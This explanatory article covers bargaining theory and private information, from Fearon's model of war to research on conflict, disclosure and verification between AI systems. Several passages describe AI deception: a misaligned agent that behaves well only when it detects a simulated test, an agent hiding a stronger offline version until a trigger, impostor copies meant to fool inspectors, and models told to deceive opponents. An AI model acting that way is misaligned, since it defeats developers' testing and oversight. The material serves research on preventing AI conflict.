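# Private information and incentives to misrepresent in bargaining between AI systems

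## How private information leads to conflict that both sides would rather avoid

In bargaining theory, private information is what one side knows about its own strength, costs or values that the other side does not. It can lead two sides into a fight that leaves both worse off than an available deal, because neither can find out how hard the other would fight and each gains by misstating how hard it would fight itself. The political scientist James Fearon gave this explanation its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He wrote about states but noted that economists explain costly lawsuits in much the same way. AI safety researchers have since asked whether advanced AI systems could fall into destructive conflicts for the same reason.

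### The puzzle and the bargaining range

Both sides know before a war starts that fighting will destroy lives and resources. Whatever the outcome, both would have done better to agree to it beforehand and avoid those losses. Fearon criticized earlier theories for explaining why a leader might find war attractive without also explaining why the two leaders could not find a settlement they both preferred.

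In his model, sides A and B divide something worth 1 in total, and A's share is x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and B wins everything otherwise. Whoever wins, A loses cA and B loses cB from the fighting itself. So A expects p − cA from war and B expects 1 − p − cB. These are their reservation values, the worst deals they would accept rather than fight. B will therefore accept any x up to p + cB. Since both losses are positive, p − cA is always lower than p + cB, and the divisions between them, which both sides prefer to war, make up the bargaining range.

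In Fearon's example, two players bargain over $100. They can go to war at a cost of $20 each, and each then has an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, minus $20), so any split that gives each at least $31 leaves both better off than fighting.

Fearon measures costs against what a side stands to gain, so a state that cares a great deal about the prize has a low cost term c even if it expects heavy losses. A low c means high resolve, the willingness to fight given the stakes and the costs. He also assumes that neither side is risk-seeking and that the prize can be divided, with side payments if necessary.

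Two sides may fight because they disagree about who would win. If both players in the $100 game are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split gives $80 to both. But two fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, a principle Fearon takes from the game theorist John Harsanyi. If their estimates differ, each must know something that the other does not. Both could gain by sharing it, since a common estimate would reveal deals that they prefer to war. On this view, ignorance alone does not explain the war, because something must also be preventing the sides from sharing what they know.

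### A gamble on the other side's resolve

Fearon's simplest game shows how a rational side can choose to risk war. A makes a demand, and B either gives way or goes to war. If A knew B's costs, it would demand exactly p + cB, the most B would concede to avoid fighting, and there would be no war.

Suppose A does not know B's costs of war. Let A's probability of winning be p = 0.5 and its own cost of war be cA = 0.2, so that A expects 0.3 from war. A resolved B has costs of 0.1 and accepts any demand up to 0.6. An unresolved B has costs of 0.4 and accepts any demand up to 0.9. A's best demand is either 0.6 or 0.9. Both types would accept 0.6, so asking for less only reduces A's share. A demand between 0.6 and 0.9 leads the resolved type to fight, as 0.9 does, and gets A less from the unresolved type.

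| A's demand | Resolved B | Unresolved B | A's expected payoff if B is unresolved with 70% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | gives way, A gets 0.6 | gives way, A gets 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | fights, A gets 0.3 | gives way, A gets 0.9 | 0.72 |

If B is unresolved with probability q, the high demand gives A an expected value of 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.6q, which exceeds the safe 0.6 when q is above one half. At q = 0.7 the expected value is 0.72, so A demands 0.9. There is then a 30% chance that B is resolved and war follows, leaving A with 0.3 and B with 0.4. Both would have done better with an even split. Neither side made a mistake, since A knew the odds and chose the demand with the higher expected value.

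The two sides in this example agree on p, but uncertainty about resolve is enough to cause conflict. Fearon uses this point against the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who held that wars usually begin when nations disagree about their relative strength.

A's own costs also affect which demand is better. If war cost A only 0.05, the high demand would be A's better choice once q passed one third; if it cost A 0.5, q would have to pass two thirds. Fearon proves a general version in which B's costs can take any value in a continuous range. Under a mild condition on how likely the different values are, A's best demand carries some risk of war if A's costs are small enough.

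### Why B cannot simply tell A

Letting B announce its type before A makes the demand would not make war less likely, because an unresolved B would also claim to be resolved. If A believed the claim, it would demand 0.6 instead of 0.9, and an unresolved B would keep 0.4 instead of 0.1. A would foresee this and learn nothing from the claim. It would still put the chance of an unresolved B at 70% and demand 0.9, and war would still follow 30% of the time.

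Game theorists call such announcements cheap talk because a side gives up nothing by making them and nobody can check them. Fearon proves that in this game cheap talk changes neither A's demand nor the overall risk of war, whatever B is able to say, as long as A does not choose at random between demands. He suspected that the result also holds when A randomises, but could not prove it. He notes that talk can have some effect in other bargaining settings, and that sides which expect to meet again in similar disputes may have a reputation to protect.

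Only an action that an unresolved B would not want to take can persuade A that B is resolved. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances and making public threats that would lose a leader political support at home if they proved empty. The action must harm an unresolved B more than a resolved one. In the worked example, an unresolved B gains 0.3 by passing for resolved, but a resolved B gains nothing by being believed, because it gets 0.4 whether A believes it and asks for 0.6 or disbelieves it and has to fight. An action that reduced both types' payoffs equally would therefore deter a resolved B before an unresolved one. A risk of war does harm an unresolved B more, since war leaves it with 0.1 and a resolved B with 0.4.

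Costly signals are an imperfect remedy for private information because sending them can raise the risk of war. If a side has some bargaining power, convincing its opponent that it is resolved would win it a better share. A resolved side may therefore rationally take steps that make war more likely, because an unresolved side would be more afraid to take them. Fearon concludes that such signals do not in general remove the risk of war by miscalculation and may even increase it. In the extreme case, fighting is itself the signal, as when a small nation fights a losing war to show that it is hard to subdue.

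A side may also want to look weaker than it is. If it reveals its capabilities, the enemy can prepare for them, and a planned first strike loses much of its value. A government may also hide its willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor. Fearon considered these reasons for concealment plausible but admitted that nobody had yet worked out their formal logic.

### July 1914 and the war of 1904

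Fearon's example of a state misjudging another's resolve is the crisis that led to the First World War. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state, Jagow, had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany could not tell from the warning that Russia was serious, because Russia would have said the same thing if it had been bluffing.

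The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, was meanwhile hiding how firmly Germany stood behind Austria and avoiding asking the British bluntly what they would do, because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. As a result, Fearon suggests, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it had become much harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

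The war of 1904 between Russia and Japan is his example of miscalculated strength. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to well over 100 percent. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew what a decade of reform had done for its own largely untested army. Most historians of the case think the Japanese government would have compromised if Russia had been willing to. Yet Japan had no good way to correct the Russian estimate. The Russians had no reason to believe a boast about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely.

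The 1914 case seems to support the theory more strongly, and Fearon's own doubts about the role of private information about strength also suggest this. If such information often caused wars, leaders who met a stubborn opponent should have concluded that it was stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear instance of such reasoning in any crisis, though leaders revise their view of an opponent's resolve all the time. He allowed that disagreements about strength may result more from the limits of human reasoning than from private information. He also granted that private information and the incentive to misrepresent it are always present in international politics, so they cannot by themselves explain why one dispute ends in war and another does not. An explanation also needs the particulars of the dispute, such as the costs and odds in the example above.

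### From states to AI systems

The model does not require A and B to be states. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation that studies how to prevent conflict between advanced AI systems, has made the most sustained attempt to apply it to AI systems. Its 2022 sequence of posts on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, includes *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022). That post defines costly conflict as an outcome that is worse for all the agents involved than some other outcome, which restates Fearon's puzzle for agents of any kind. The definition is broad, and Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni concede that it does not single out the catastrophic cases.

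They then ask how agents that maximise expected utility could reach such an outcome, and they believe their list of causes is complete except for a few implausible edge cases. The first cause is private information. As in the example, one side finds it worthwhile to gamble that the other will give in.

Fearon's other main explanation of war is an inability to commit. Two sides may know everything about each other and still fight, because neither can bind itself to keep a bargain. A country that expects its neighbour to grow much stronger may attack now, and disclosure would not help, because the neighbour cannot credibly promise to leave its new strength unused.

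Clifton and colleagues add miscoordination to Fearon's explanations for conflict. Fearon left it out by assuming that agents find an efficient outcome whenever rational play allows one. Each side might commit in advance to accept only certain settlements and to punish anything else. If each guesses wrongly about what the other will insist on, their commitments are incompatible, and they fight even though a peaceful agreement was available.

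Conflict-prone preferences, such as spite or a taste for risk, differ somewhat from the other causes of conflict. An agent that wanted only to harm its opponent would lose nothing by fighting, so the result would not count as costly conflict under the definition. The authors think such pure cases are unlikely. Milder spite is more worrying because it narrows the bargaining range, which makes the other problems worse. In the worked example, if A's pleasure in B's losses cut A's net cost of war from 0.2 to 0.05, A would gamble on the high demand at odds of one in three instead of one in two.

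Fearon's third and least favoured explanation, that the prize cannot be divided, plays little part. CLR's earlier research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), had already set it aside using an argument from the political scientist Robert Powell. If two countries agree that one of them would win a war with probability p, they can hold a lottery with those odds for the whole territory and avoid the losses from fighting, provided they have some way to bind the loser to the result.

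The 2020 agenda kept Fearon's phrase, "incentives to misrepresent", while the 2022 sequence uses "incentives not to disclose". The new wording suits AI systems better. The leaders in Fearon's account can only make claims, whereas an AI system might be able to let another inspect its code or its goals. A lie would fail under inspection, but the system could still refuse to be inspected. Clifton and colleagues describe an agent that might refuse because full disclosure would expose a weakness to its rival, a problem close to Japan's over its war plans. Sometimes the possibility of verifiable disclosure leads agents of every type to reveal their private information (unraveling). In other cases, a side would reveal what it knows only if the other were bound to a stated agreement (conditional disclosure). The sequence also allows for agents that are willing to disclose but have no means of doing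 so.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to a war between AI systems and humanity. Goldstein argues that the two sides would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and humans and AI systems may draw different conclusions from the same data. He adds that so much initial uncertainty may give a bluff a larger effect than usual. The point about bluffing is the closest to Fearon's mechanism, but much of the argument does not involve private information in his strict sense, since two parties that reason differently from shared evidence are not hiding anything from each other.

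Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model the same conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, a commitment problem in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts and hold property, so that continued trade becomes worth more to both sides than victory. An appendix to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts Fearon's signalling games, in which states want to prove their resolve, to a state that wants to prove its restraint. This state may soon gain a decisive advantage from powerful AI, and only it knows whether it would use that advantage against a rival. It wants to show that it would not, so that the rival does not attack first.

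In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) put information asymmetries first among seven risk factors for interactions among AI systems. They attribute failed bargains to the same trade-off A faces in the example, where asking for more raises the risk of refusal. They warn that general advances in AI may not remove this problem by default, because it comes from the agents' incentives rather than a lack of ability. The example supports this, since A already calculates perfectly and a more capable A would make the same demand.

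## When agents would reveal what they know: results from game theory

Cheap talk achieves nothing in Fearon's game, where A makes one demand and B accepts it or fights. Other procedures might do better, such as trading offers for months or reporting in confidence to a mediator. Economists have worked out what any such procedure can achieve when neither side can prove anything, and their results are the baseline for judging what verifiable disclosure adds.

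### Bargaining without proof

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) studies a seller who owns one object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows what the object is worth to itself, but knows only the range and probabilities of the other's possible values. Ideally, the seller would sell the object whenever the buyer values it more, neither side would gain by lying, and neither would expect to lose by taking part. The paper proves that no procedure can meet all three conditions without a subsidy from an outsider if the two ranges overlap and every value within them is possible.

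The proof covers every possible procedure because of a result called the revelation principle. For any bargaining game, a mediator could ask each side for its value in confidence, work out how a rational side with that value would have played, and impose the resulting outcome. If a side could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by playing the original game differently, which contradicts the assumption that it was already playing its best. So it is enough to examine procedures in which both sides report honestly.

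If each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best procedure completes a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25. In a simple game that achieves this, both sides name a price at the same moment and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. The seller asks for more than its value and the buyer offers less. A seller with a value of 0.5 asks for about 0.58 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they miss a sale that would have benefited both. Seven in sixteen of the worthwhile sales fail this way, but they are the least valuable ones and make up only about 16% of the possible gains.

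The theorem depends on its assumptions. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 brings about every worthwhile sale. *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, by Garratt and Pycia, shows that efficient trade is also possible if the parties are risk-averse enough.

Unlike a buyer and a seller, who may have nothing to gain from trading, two sides facing a war always have a bargaining range. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Fey and Ramsay used the revelation principle to study whether some procedure could then guarantee peace when either side can reject a settlement and fight, even after seeing its terms. They found that the answer depends on what the sides are uncertain about.

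If everyone knows the odds of victory and only the costs of war are private, an arbitrator can guarantee peace by proposing to divide the prize according to those odds. Both sides prefer this division to war, whatever their costs. In the earlier example, it would be an even split. But a procedure that always keeps the peace must give every type of a side the same settlement on average. If resolved types received more, unresolved types would imitate them, since doing so would carry no risk of war. A side that can choose its own demand may also not want an arbitrator. In the example, A expects 0.72 from its gamble, which is more than it would get from an even split.

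Uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with. Suppose each army is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong army beats a weak one 90% of the time, and equal armies have even odds. A side with a strong army then expects to win with probability 0.7. If war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, a side with a strong army will not settle for less than 0.6. A peaceful procedure must again treat a side the same whether its army is strong or weak, so it would have to give each side at least 0.6, which is impossible when there is only 1 to divide.

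Fey and Ramsay show that when strength is private information, no negotiating procedure can guarantee peace if the two sides' total cost of war is below a threshold. The threshold is the sum of the chances of winning that the strongest type on each side would give itself, minus 1. In the example, the threshold is 0.4 and the total cost is 0.2, so a third party would have to put in at least 0.2 to make up the difference.

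### Unraveling

These results change if a side can prove what it knows. It can no longer lie successfully, though it can still keep silent. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that silence may not help it either.

Suppose B's cost of war could be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, that B can prove the true figure to A, and that B would get a better deal by proving its resolve than by fighting. If every type kept silent, A would treat them all as average. The type with a cost of 0.1 is more resolved than average, so it discloses. A then knows that a silent B has a cost of at least 0.2 and demands more from it. The type with a cost of 0.2 is now the most resolved of those still silent, so it discloses too, and then the type with a cost of 0.3 does the same. Only the type with a cost of 0.4 has nothing to gain from disclosing, and A can infer its cost from its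 silence.

The earlier example has only two types, so the process takes one step. A resolved B proves that its cost is 0.1, and A demands 0.6. A silent B must be unresolved, so A demands 0.9 and gets it. War no longer occurs, and A's expected payoff rises from 0.72 to 0.81.

A resolved B, however, still gets only the 0.4 it would get by fighting, so it would stay silent if disclosure had even a slight downside. To have a reason to disclose, it needs a share of the 0.3 that the two sides save by avoiding war. An even split of these savings would give B 0.55 and A 0.45. But once A has seen the proof, it would do better to demand 0.6, so B needs A to commit to the split beforehand.

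Unraveling also fails if A is unsure whether B can disclose, a case the economist Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose only half of all Bs, resolved or not, can prove their costs. A silent B might then be a resolved one without proof. A still finds the gamble worthwhile and demands 0.9, and war follows 15% of the time, half as often as before.

Sometimes the other side can respond in only a few ways, and better evidence would not change its response. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2022), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, give the example of a seller whose product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The seller profits only from selling a bundle, which the buyer takes if expected quality is at least 0.75. If the seller proves only that quality is above 0.5, the buyer expects it to be 0.75 on average and takes the bundle. Sellers with excellent products have no reason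 to prove more, because they make the sale anyway, and sellers with mediocre products above 0.5 make it too. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium of this game, so the theory does not settle which will occur.

It also matters which types want to pass for which others. Jeanne Hagenbach and colleagues proved in 2014 that full unraveling is possible whenever there is no circle of types in which each wants to pass for the next. There is no such circle if every B wants to seem more resolved than it is. But Fearon's account includes strong states that hide their capabilities to surprise an enemy. If strong types want to look weak while weak types want to look strong, they form a circle, and the result no longer applies.

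### Inspectors who would see too much

Proof of strength may also expose something that the other side could exploit. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, illustrate this with a model of war adapted from the political scientists Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar. A offers B a share of a disputed territory, and they fight if B refuses. B's army may be strong or weak. B also has a weak point in one of two places, and A considers each place equally likely. Inspectors who assessed B's army would also discover where the weak point is.

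Suppose B would win a war with probability 0.6 if strong and 0.3 if weak, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is strong. B accepts any offer at least equal to its expected payoff from war, which is 0.2 if it is weak and 0.5 if it is strong. Offering 0.2 gives A 0.8 if B is weak and a war worth 0.3 if B is strong, or 0.65 on average. Offering 0.5 would give A only 0.5, so A makes the low offer, and B fights if it is strong. An earlier workshop version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), derives the general threshold for this gamble. With these numbers, A makes the low offer whenever it thinks the chance that B is strong is below 60%.

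A can also launch a sneak attack on the weak point, whether or not there is a war. A gains 0.1 and B loses, say, 0.3 if the attack hits the right place, but A loses 0.2 if it hits the wrong one. Without inspections, A would have to guess and would lose 0.05 on average, so it does not attack. After an inspection, it would attack and gain 0.1 for certain.

A strong B that let the inspectors in would receive an offer of 0.5 and then lose 0.3 to the sneak attack, leaving it with 0.2, compared with 0.5 from fighting. Even an offer of 0.7, which would give B everything the two sides save by avoiding war, would leave it with only 0.4. So a strong B refuses inspection, A learns nothing from the refusal, and war still happens 30% of the time.

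If B could prove its strength without exposing the weak point, ordinary unraveling would solve the problem. The workshop version has another example in which even a free choice of what to disclose does not solve it. A village's warriors camp somewhere on a mountain, and the higher the camp, the tougher the warriors. An enemy will drop paratroopers where it thinks the camp is, and the village wants them to land as high as possible. Villages with high camps disclose the location, while those with low camps keep silent because the enemy's best guess is higher than their actual camp, and the silent villages end up at war.

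### Disclosure on a condition

A strong B would let the inspectors in if A had bound itself to offer 0.6 and to leave the weak point alone. B would then get 0.6 instead of 0.5, and A would get 0.4 instead of the 0.3 it expects from fighting a strong B. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such arrangements are available very generally, provided that agents can use commitment devices that respond to one another.

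Their work builds on program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma each submit a program that can read the other's source code. If both submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against anything else, both cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program. Françoise Forges extended commitment devices to games with private information in 2013. The players in her model can report what they know but cannot prove it, so any outcome they reach must still be incentive compatible.

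In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version, a device chooses an action and which players to disclose its owner's private information to. Both choices depend on the other players' devices. The players settle on a target outcome and a matching set of devices. A device discloses only to players who have submitted the agreed device. If every player has done so, it plays its part in the target outcome; otherwise it punishes whoever deviated. Each device checks which devices the others are using instead of predicting what they will do, which avoids a loop in which each waits for the other's decision.

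The punishers tell a deviator nothing, because information could help it withstand the punishment. In the example, B can punish A by fighting no matter what A offers. A then gets 0.6 against a weak B and 0.3 against a strong one, or 0.51 on average. If B had already disclosed its weak point, A could add a successful sneak attack and get 0.61. With more than two players, the players who keep to the agreement share information with one another to coordinate the punishment. They do not need to know the deviator's type, because the theorem requires a punishment that works against every type. Earlier devices, proposed by Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes, disclosed unconditionally, which left the punishers open to exploitation and ruled out some of these outcomes.

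Incentive compatibility stops being a constraint because the outcome depends on proven types. If B could only report its type, a weak B would claim to be strong and collect 0.6. With verifiable disclosure, a weak B cannot prove that it is strong, and if it used a device that withheld the evidence, A would punish it for not using the agreed device. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not apply for the same reason. A buyer and a seller who could prove their values under these conditions could trade whenever the buyer's value was higher, at a price midway between their values.

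The remaining requirement is that each type of each side must expect at least its guaranteed minimum, which is the most it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff and told it nothing. A side that deviates gets no more than this minimum, so no side gains by deviating from an outcome that meets the requirement. Every such outcome that is efficient is therefore an equilibrium.

### A program that discloses conditionally

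The devices in the theorem recognise only the exact devices in the agreed set, so a program that behaved identically but had one extra line of code would count as a deviation. To avoid this, DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote ϵGroundedFairSIRBot, a program that responds to how other programs would behave. (SIR stands for strategic information revelation.) It extends a program by Caspar Oesterheld that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ϵ and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent would do against it. Without the chance of unconditional cooperation, two such programs would simulate each other forever.

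When ϵGroundedFairSIRBot chooses an action, it first simulates the other programs to check whether they would disclose their information. If any would not, it punishes. If all would, it then simulates whether they would also play their parts in the target outcome, and plays its own part only if they would. It occasionally skips this second check.

A separate routine decides whether to disclose private information. It discloses unconditionally with probability ϵ. Otherwise, it discloses to another program only if that program would disclose in return and would either play its part or join in punishing a deviator.

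A shared random signal determines when the programs skip their checks, so copies of the program skip them together and the chain of simulations ends. The signal does not reveal how deep in the chain a program is. A program that could tell it was in a simulation might cooperate there and then defect in the real game.

The skipped checks make the program slightly exploitable, since a deviator sometimes escapes punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that nobody can gain more than δ = u((1−ϵ)^−2 − 1) by deviating, where u is the highest payoff in the game. For ϵ = 0.01 and u = 1, δ is about 0.02. The program also has to cut some simulations short, so there is a small chance that it punishes another program that would have cooperated.

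A smaller ϵ reduces the possible gain from cheating but lengthens the chain of simulations. The chain is certain to end only when the signal triggers unconditional behaviour at two successive levels, which takes roughly 10,000 levels on average when ϵ is 0.01. The number of simulations grows exponentially with depth, so running the program as written would be impractical unless it could reuse earlier results. The program is useful because it shows that conditional disclosure does not require identical code.

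### Choosing among equilibria

The theorem shows that an efficient equilibrium exists, but not that agents will choose it. The war example has many efficient equilibria, and the two sides rank them differently. In one, a strong B gets 0.6 and a weak B gets the 0.2 it would have accepted anyway. In another, which DiGiovanni and Clifton use, B's share equals its chance of winning.

| Arrangement | Weak B gets | Strong B gets | A gets on average |
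|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0.2 | 0.5 (war) | 0.65 |
| Strong B discloses unconditionally | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.74 |
| Conditional disclosure, weak B gets its minimum offer | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| Conditional disclosure, shares follow the odds of victory | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.61 |

A weak B prefers the last arrangement, while A prefers the one above it and would do better still with no disclosure. If A submits a device that accepts only one division and B submits one that accepts only the other, each device treats the other as a deviator and the result is war. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge this problem and suggest that agents will need to coordinate on a target outcome or be flexible about it.

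In the CLR sequence, Clifton concludes from the theorem that agents who fail to disclose conditionally must be unable to do so. This is too strong, because agents fully able to disclose could still fail to do so if each had committed to a different deal. Clifton says in the same post that no amount of disclosure or commitment ability removes this risk of incompatible commitments.

The theorem also assumes that each side can read the other's device, be sure that it governs the other's behaviour, and rely on it to be binding. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no present human institution or AI system has these abilities to the necessary degree, and they offer the result as an ideal standard. Partial progress towards that standard might not reduce conflict. Clifton warns that more credible commitments could encourage agents to make threats more often, and reports that in some of CLR's unpublished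 models, losses from conflict rise as a result.

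## How one AI system could verify what another discloses

Conditional disclosure requires evidence that nobody can fake, and states struggle to supply it safely. In 1904 Japan could not have shown Russian officers its army and war plans and then made them forget. But AI systems are software, which can be copied, read line by line and erased. Clifton suggests that AI systems could copy themselves and let their counterparts inspect the copies until they understood the commitments in place. Two systems could also build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

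But an agent that shares its code to show how it will behave may also reveal its private information, which the other side can read without disclosing anything in return. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a secure box to prevent this.

### The secure box

The protocol has four steps:

1. Each agent places a copy of itself in the box. The copies cannot act on anything outside it.
2. The copies read each other's full code, including the private information and the commitment devices.
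3. Each copy reports to its original what the devices would do and whatever information they would disclose.
4. If a copy tries to send out anything that another agent's device refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

In the war example, A's copy would see B's weak point, but A itself would learn nothing unless its device met B's conditions. The agents and their copies make every decision, so they need no mediator, though they need to trust the box.

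DiGiovanni and Clifton also suggest building agents in separate modules, so that an agent could reveal the code for its strategy without revealing the code for its private information. That might work for a troop count stored in a file, but it seems less suited to an agent's resolve, because what an agent wants is likely to shape every part of its strategy.

Cryptography might replace or strengthen the box. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another. Privacy-preserving smart contracts are programs that carry out an agreement automatically and hide its details from the public. Here the original agents would count as the public, so only their copies would see the details.

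### Whether the copy is genuine

A weak B could write a program that resembles a strong B and put that in the box. Even if the box worked perfectly, A would still treat B as strong, so disclosure would be no better than cheap talk.

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that an agent must show that the code it shares really governs its behaviour, but they do not explain how. A reader of Clifton's post asked how anyone would tell a true copy from a fake. Someone replying on the authors' behalf conceded that, as far as they knew, the literature on mutually readable programs had not addressed the question. The authors had assumed that very capable systems might find an answer, but the respondent added that such systems might just as well find new ways to deceive each other.

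Another reader suggested giving the other side access to the machine the agent communicates from, but noted that the agent could still keep a more powerful version elsewhere, perhaps offline until some trigger or date.

Cryptographers have made progress on the narrower problem of proving that a particular model produced a particular output. Proofs that cover the whole computation are slow to generate, and one earlier system needs about 15 minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that cuts proof generation time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a sample of the computation. The server first commits to a record of every neuron's value, which it cannot change afterwards. The client picks an output neuron at random and uses the agreed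 model's weights to check its value against the neurons that feed into it. The client then moves to one of those neurons and repeats the check until it reaches the input.

In experiments with an image classifier and the language model Llama-2-7B, several natural ways of forging the record failed. The method is designed to catch a substitute whose behaviour differs substantially from the agreed model's, so a copy altered to act differently in one rare situation might pass. The method also reveals some of the model's internals. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) keeps them hidden with zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing why. Its demonstration system, ZK-DeepSeek, proves that an answer came from a version of DeepSeek-V3 that the provider has committed to.

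Both methods verify only that a model is the same one the two sides have already accepted as the true one. A weak B could commit to the impostor from the start. The proofs would be more useful if A had dealt with the committed model for years and wanted to confirm it was still dealing with the same one.

### Copies that know where they are

Even a genuine copy of an AI system could mislead an inspector by behaving well only while being inspected. DiGiovanni and Clifton's program therefore does not reveal how deep in a chain of simulations it is running.

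*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) models developers who simulate an agent and deploy it only if it behaves as intended. In one example, a misaligned agent, once deployed, receives a payoff of 10 for its preferred action and 1 for the intended one. If it misbehaves in a simulation, the game ends and it gets nothing. An agent that can recognise the simulation behaves well there and then collects 10. An agent that cannot tell the difference must misbehave with the same probability x in both. If it faces n tests in a row before deployment, its expected payoff is (1 − x)ⁿ(1 + 9x). With one test, its best choice is to misbehave with probability 4/9, for an expected payoff of about 2.8. With nine tests, its best choice is never to misbehave.

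Simulation can also support cooperation when agents watch it together. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), the players observe a simulation of their own game, in which the simulated players may observe a further simulation, and so on. Players at each level act only after the deeper levels have finished, much as players in a repeated game act after seeing earlier rounds. The paper proves that this setup is strategically equivalent to a repeated game, so cooperation that normally depends on repeated dealings becomes possible in a single encounter.

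These results require simulations that the agent cannot distinguish from reality. A copy of the agent in a secure box where a rival can read its code would have good reason to suspect that it was in a simulation. The protocol therefore works best if the rival can understand the code without running it.

### Reading another agent's commitments

That kind of reading may be impossible for neural networks. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that feeding one network's weights into another is computationally impractical and has no clear meaning, partly because many different sets of weights can represent the same behaviour. They give this as their reason for having agents write strategies as source code, but they did not test it. DiGiovanni and Clifton likewise doubt that independently trained networks could understand each other's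 commitments unless their developers had coordinated.

Even ordinary code used to be hard for programs to analyse. In a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament where programs could read one another's source code, this analysis was so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026). The paper instead uses a language model to interpret strategies written in prose.

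Language models are much better at reading code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% of the time when they had replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance.

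The researchers then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs that played each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a coin-collecting game. Each program received its opponent's code, and after every match the models could study their opponent's last program and rewrite their own. Some models were told to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceivers tried to exploit their opponents more but did not do much better than them. In a simulation where successful types spread, honest and deceptive populations were each stable in the prisoner's dilemma, while models told only to maximise their score took over in the coin game.

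These experiments suggest that current models could read a commitment written as code. The true-copy problem didn't arise, because the researchers ran exactly the programs that the models submitted. A program also reveals little about the model that wrote it. Both sides knew the payoffs, so neither had private information about its resolve.

### Bargaining inside sealed hardware

Full transparency can be dangerous when an agent has something others could steal. In one example from *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), Alice can cooperate with Bob for 100 each or try to guess his password and steal his profits. A correct guess gives her 200 and a wrong one costs her 999. If she could cheaply simulate Bob, she would learn the password. The paper also describes a game in which both players prefer simulation to be neither cheap nor prohibitively expensive.

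The proposal closest to the secure box comes from the economics of invention. An inventor who describes an idea to an investor risks having it stolen, but an investor will not pay for an idea without seeing it. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents for the two sides negotiate inside a trusted execution environment, hardware designed to run a program while keeping its data secret from outsiders. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent. If both agents accept a price, the hardware releases the invention and the payment, and otherwise it deletes the session.

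In the model, an inventor who fears theft discloses nothing. With the hardware, the inventor discloses everything and the two sides split the gain from investment evenly. If an invention is worth 100 with investment and 40 without it, the investor pays 70 and keeps 30. A cap on the investor's budget limits the damage if the investor's agent makes mistakes.

The arrangement verifies data, because the investor's agent can examine the invention itself. It does not establish who the agents are or how hard they would fight. Stephenson and colleagues recognise that the hardware is imperfect and suggest splitting a secret among several providers, who would face penalties if caught colluding. This protects only secrets worth less than some threshold, and information that could decide a war might well be worth more than any penalty a hardware provider could pay.

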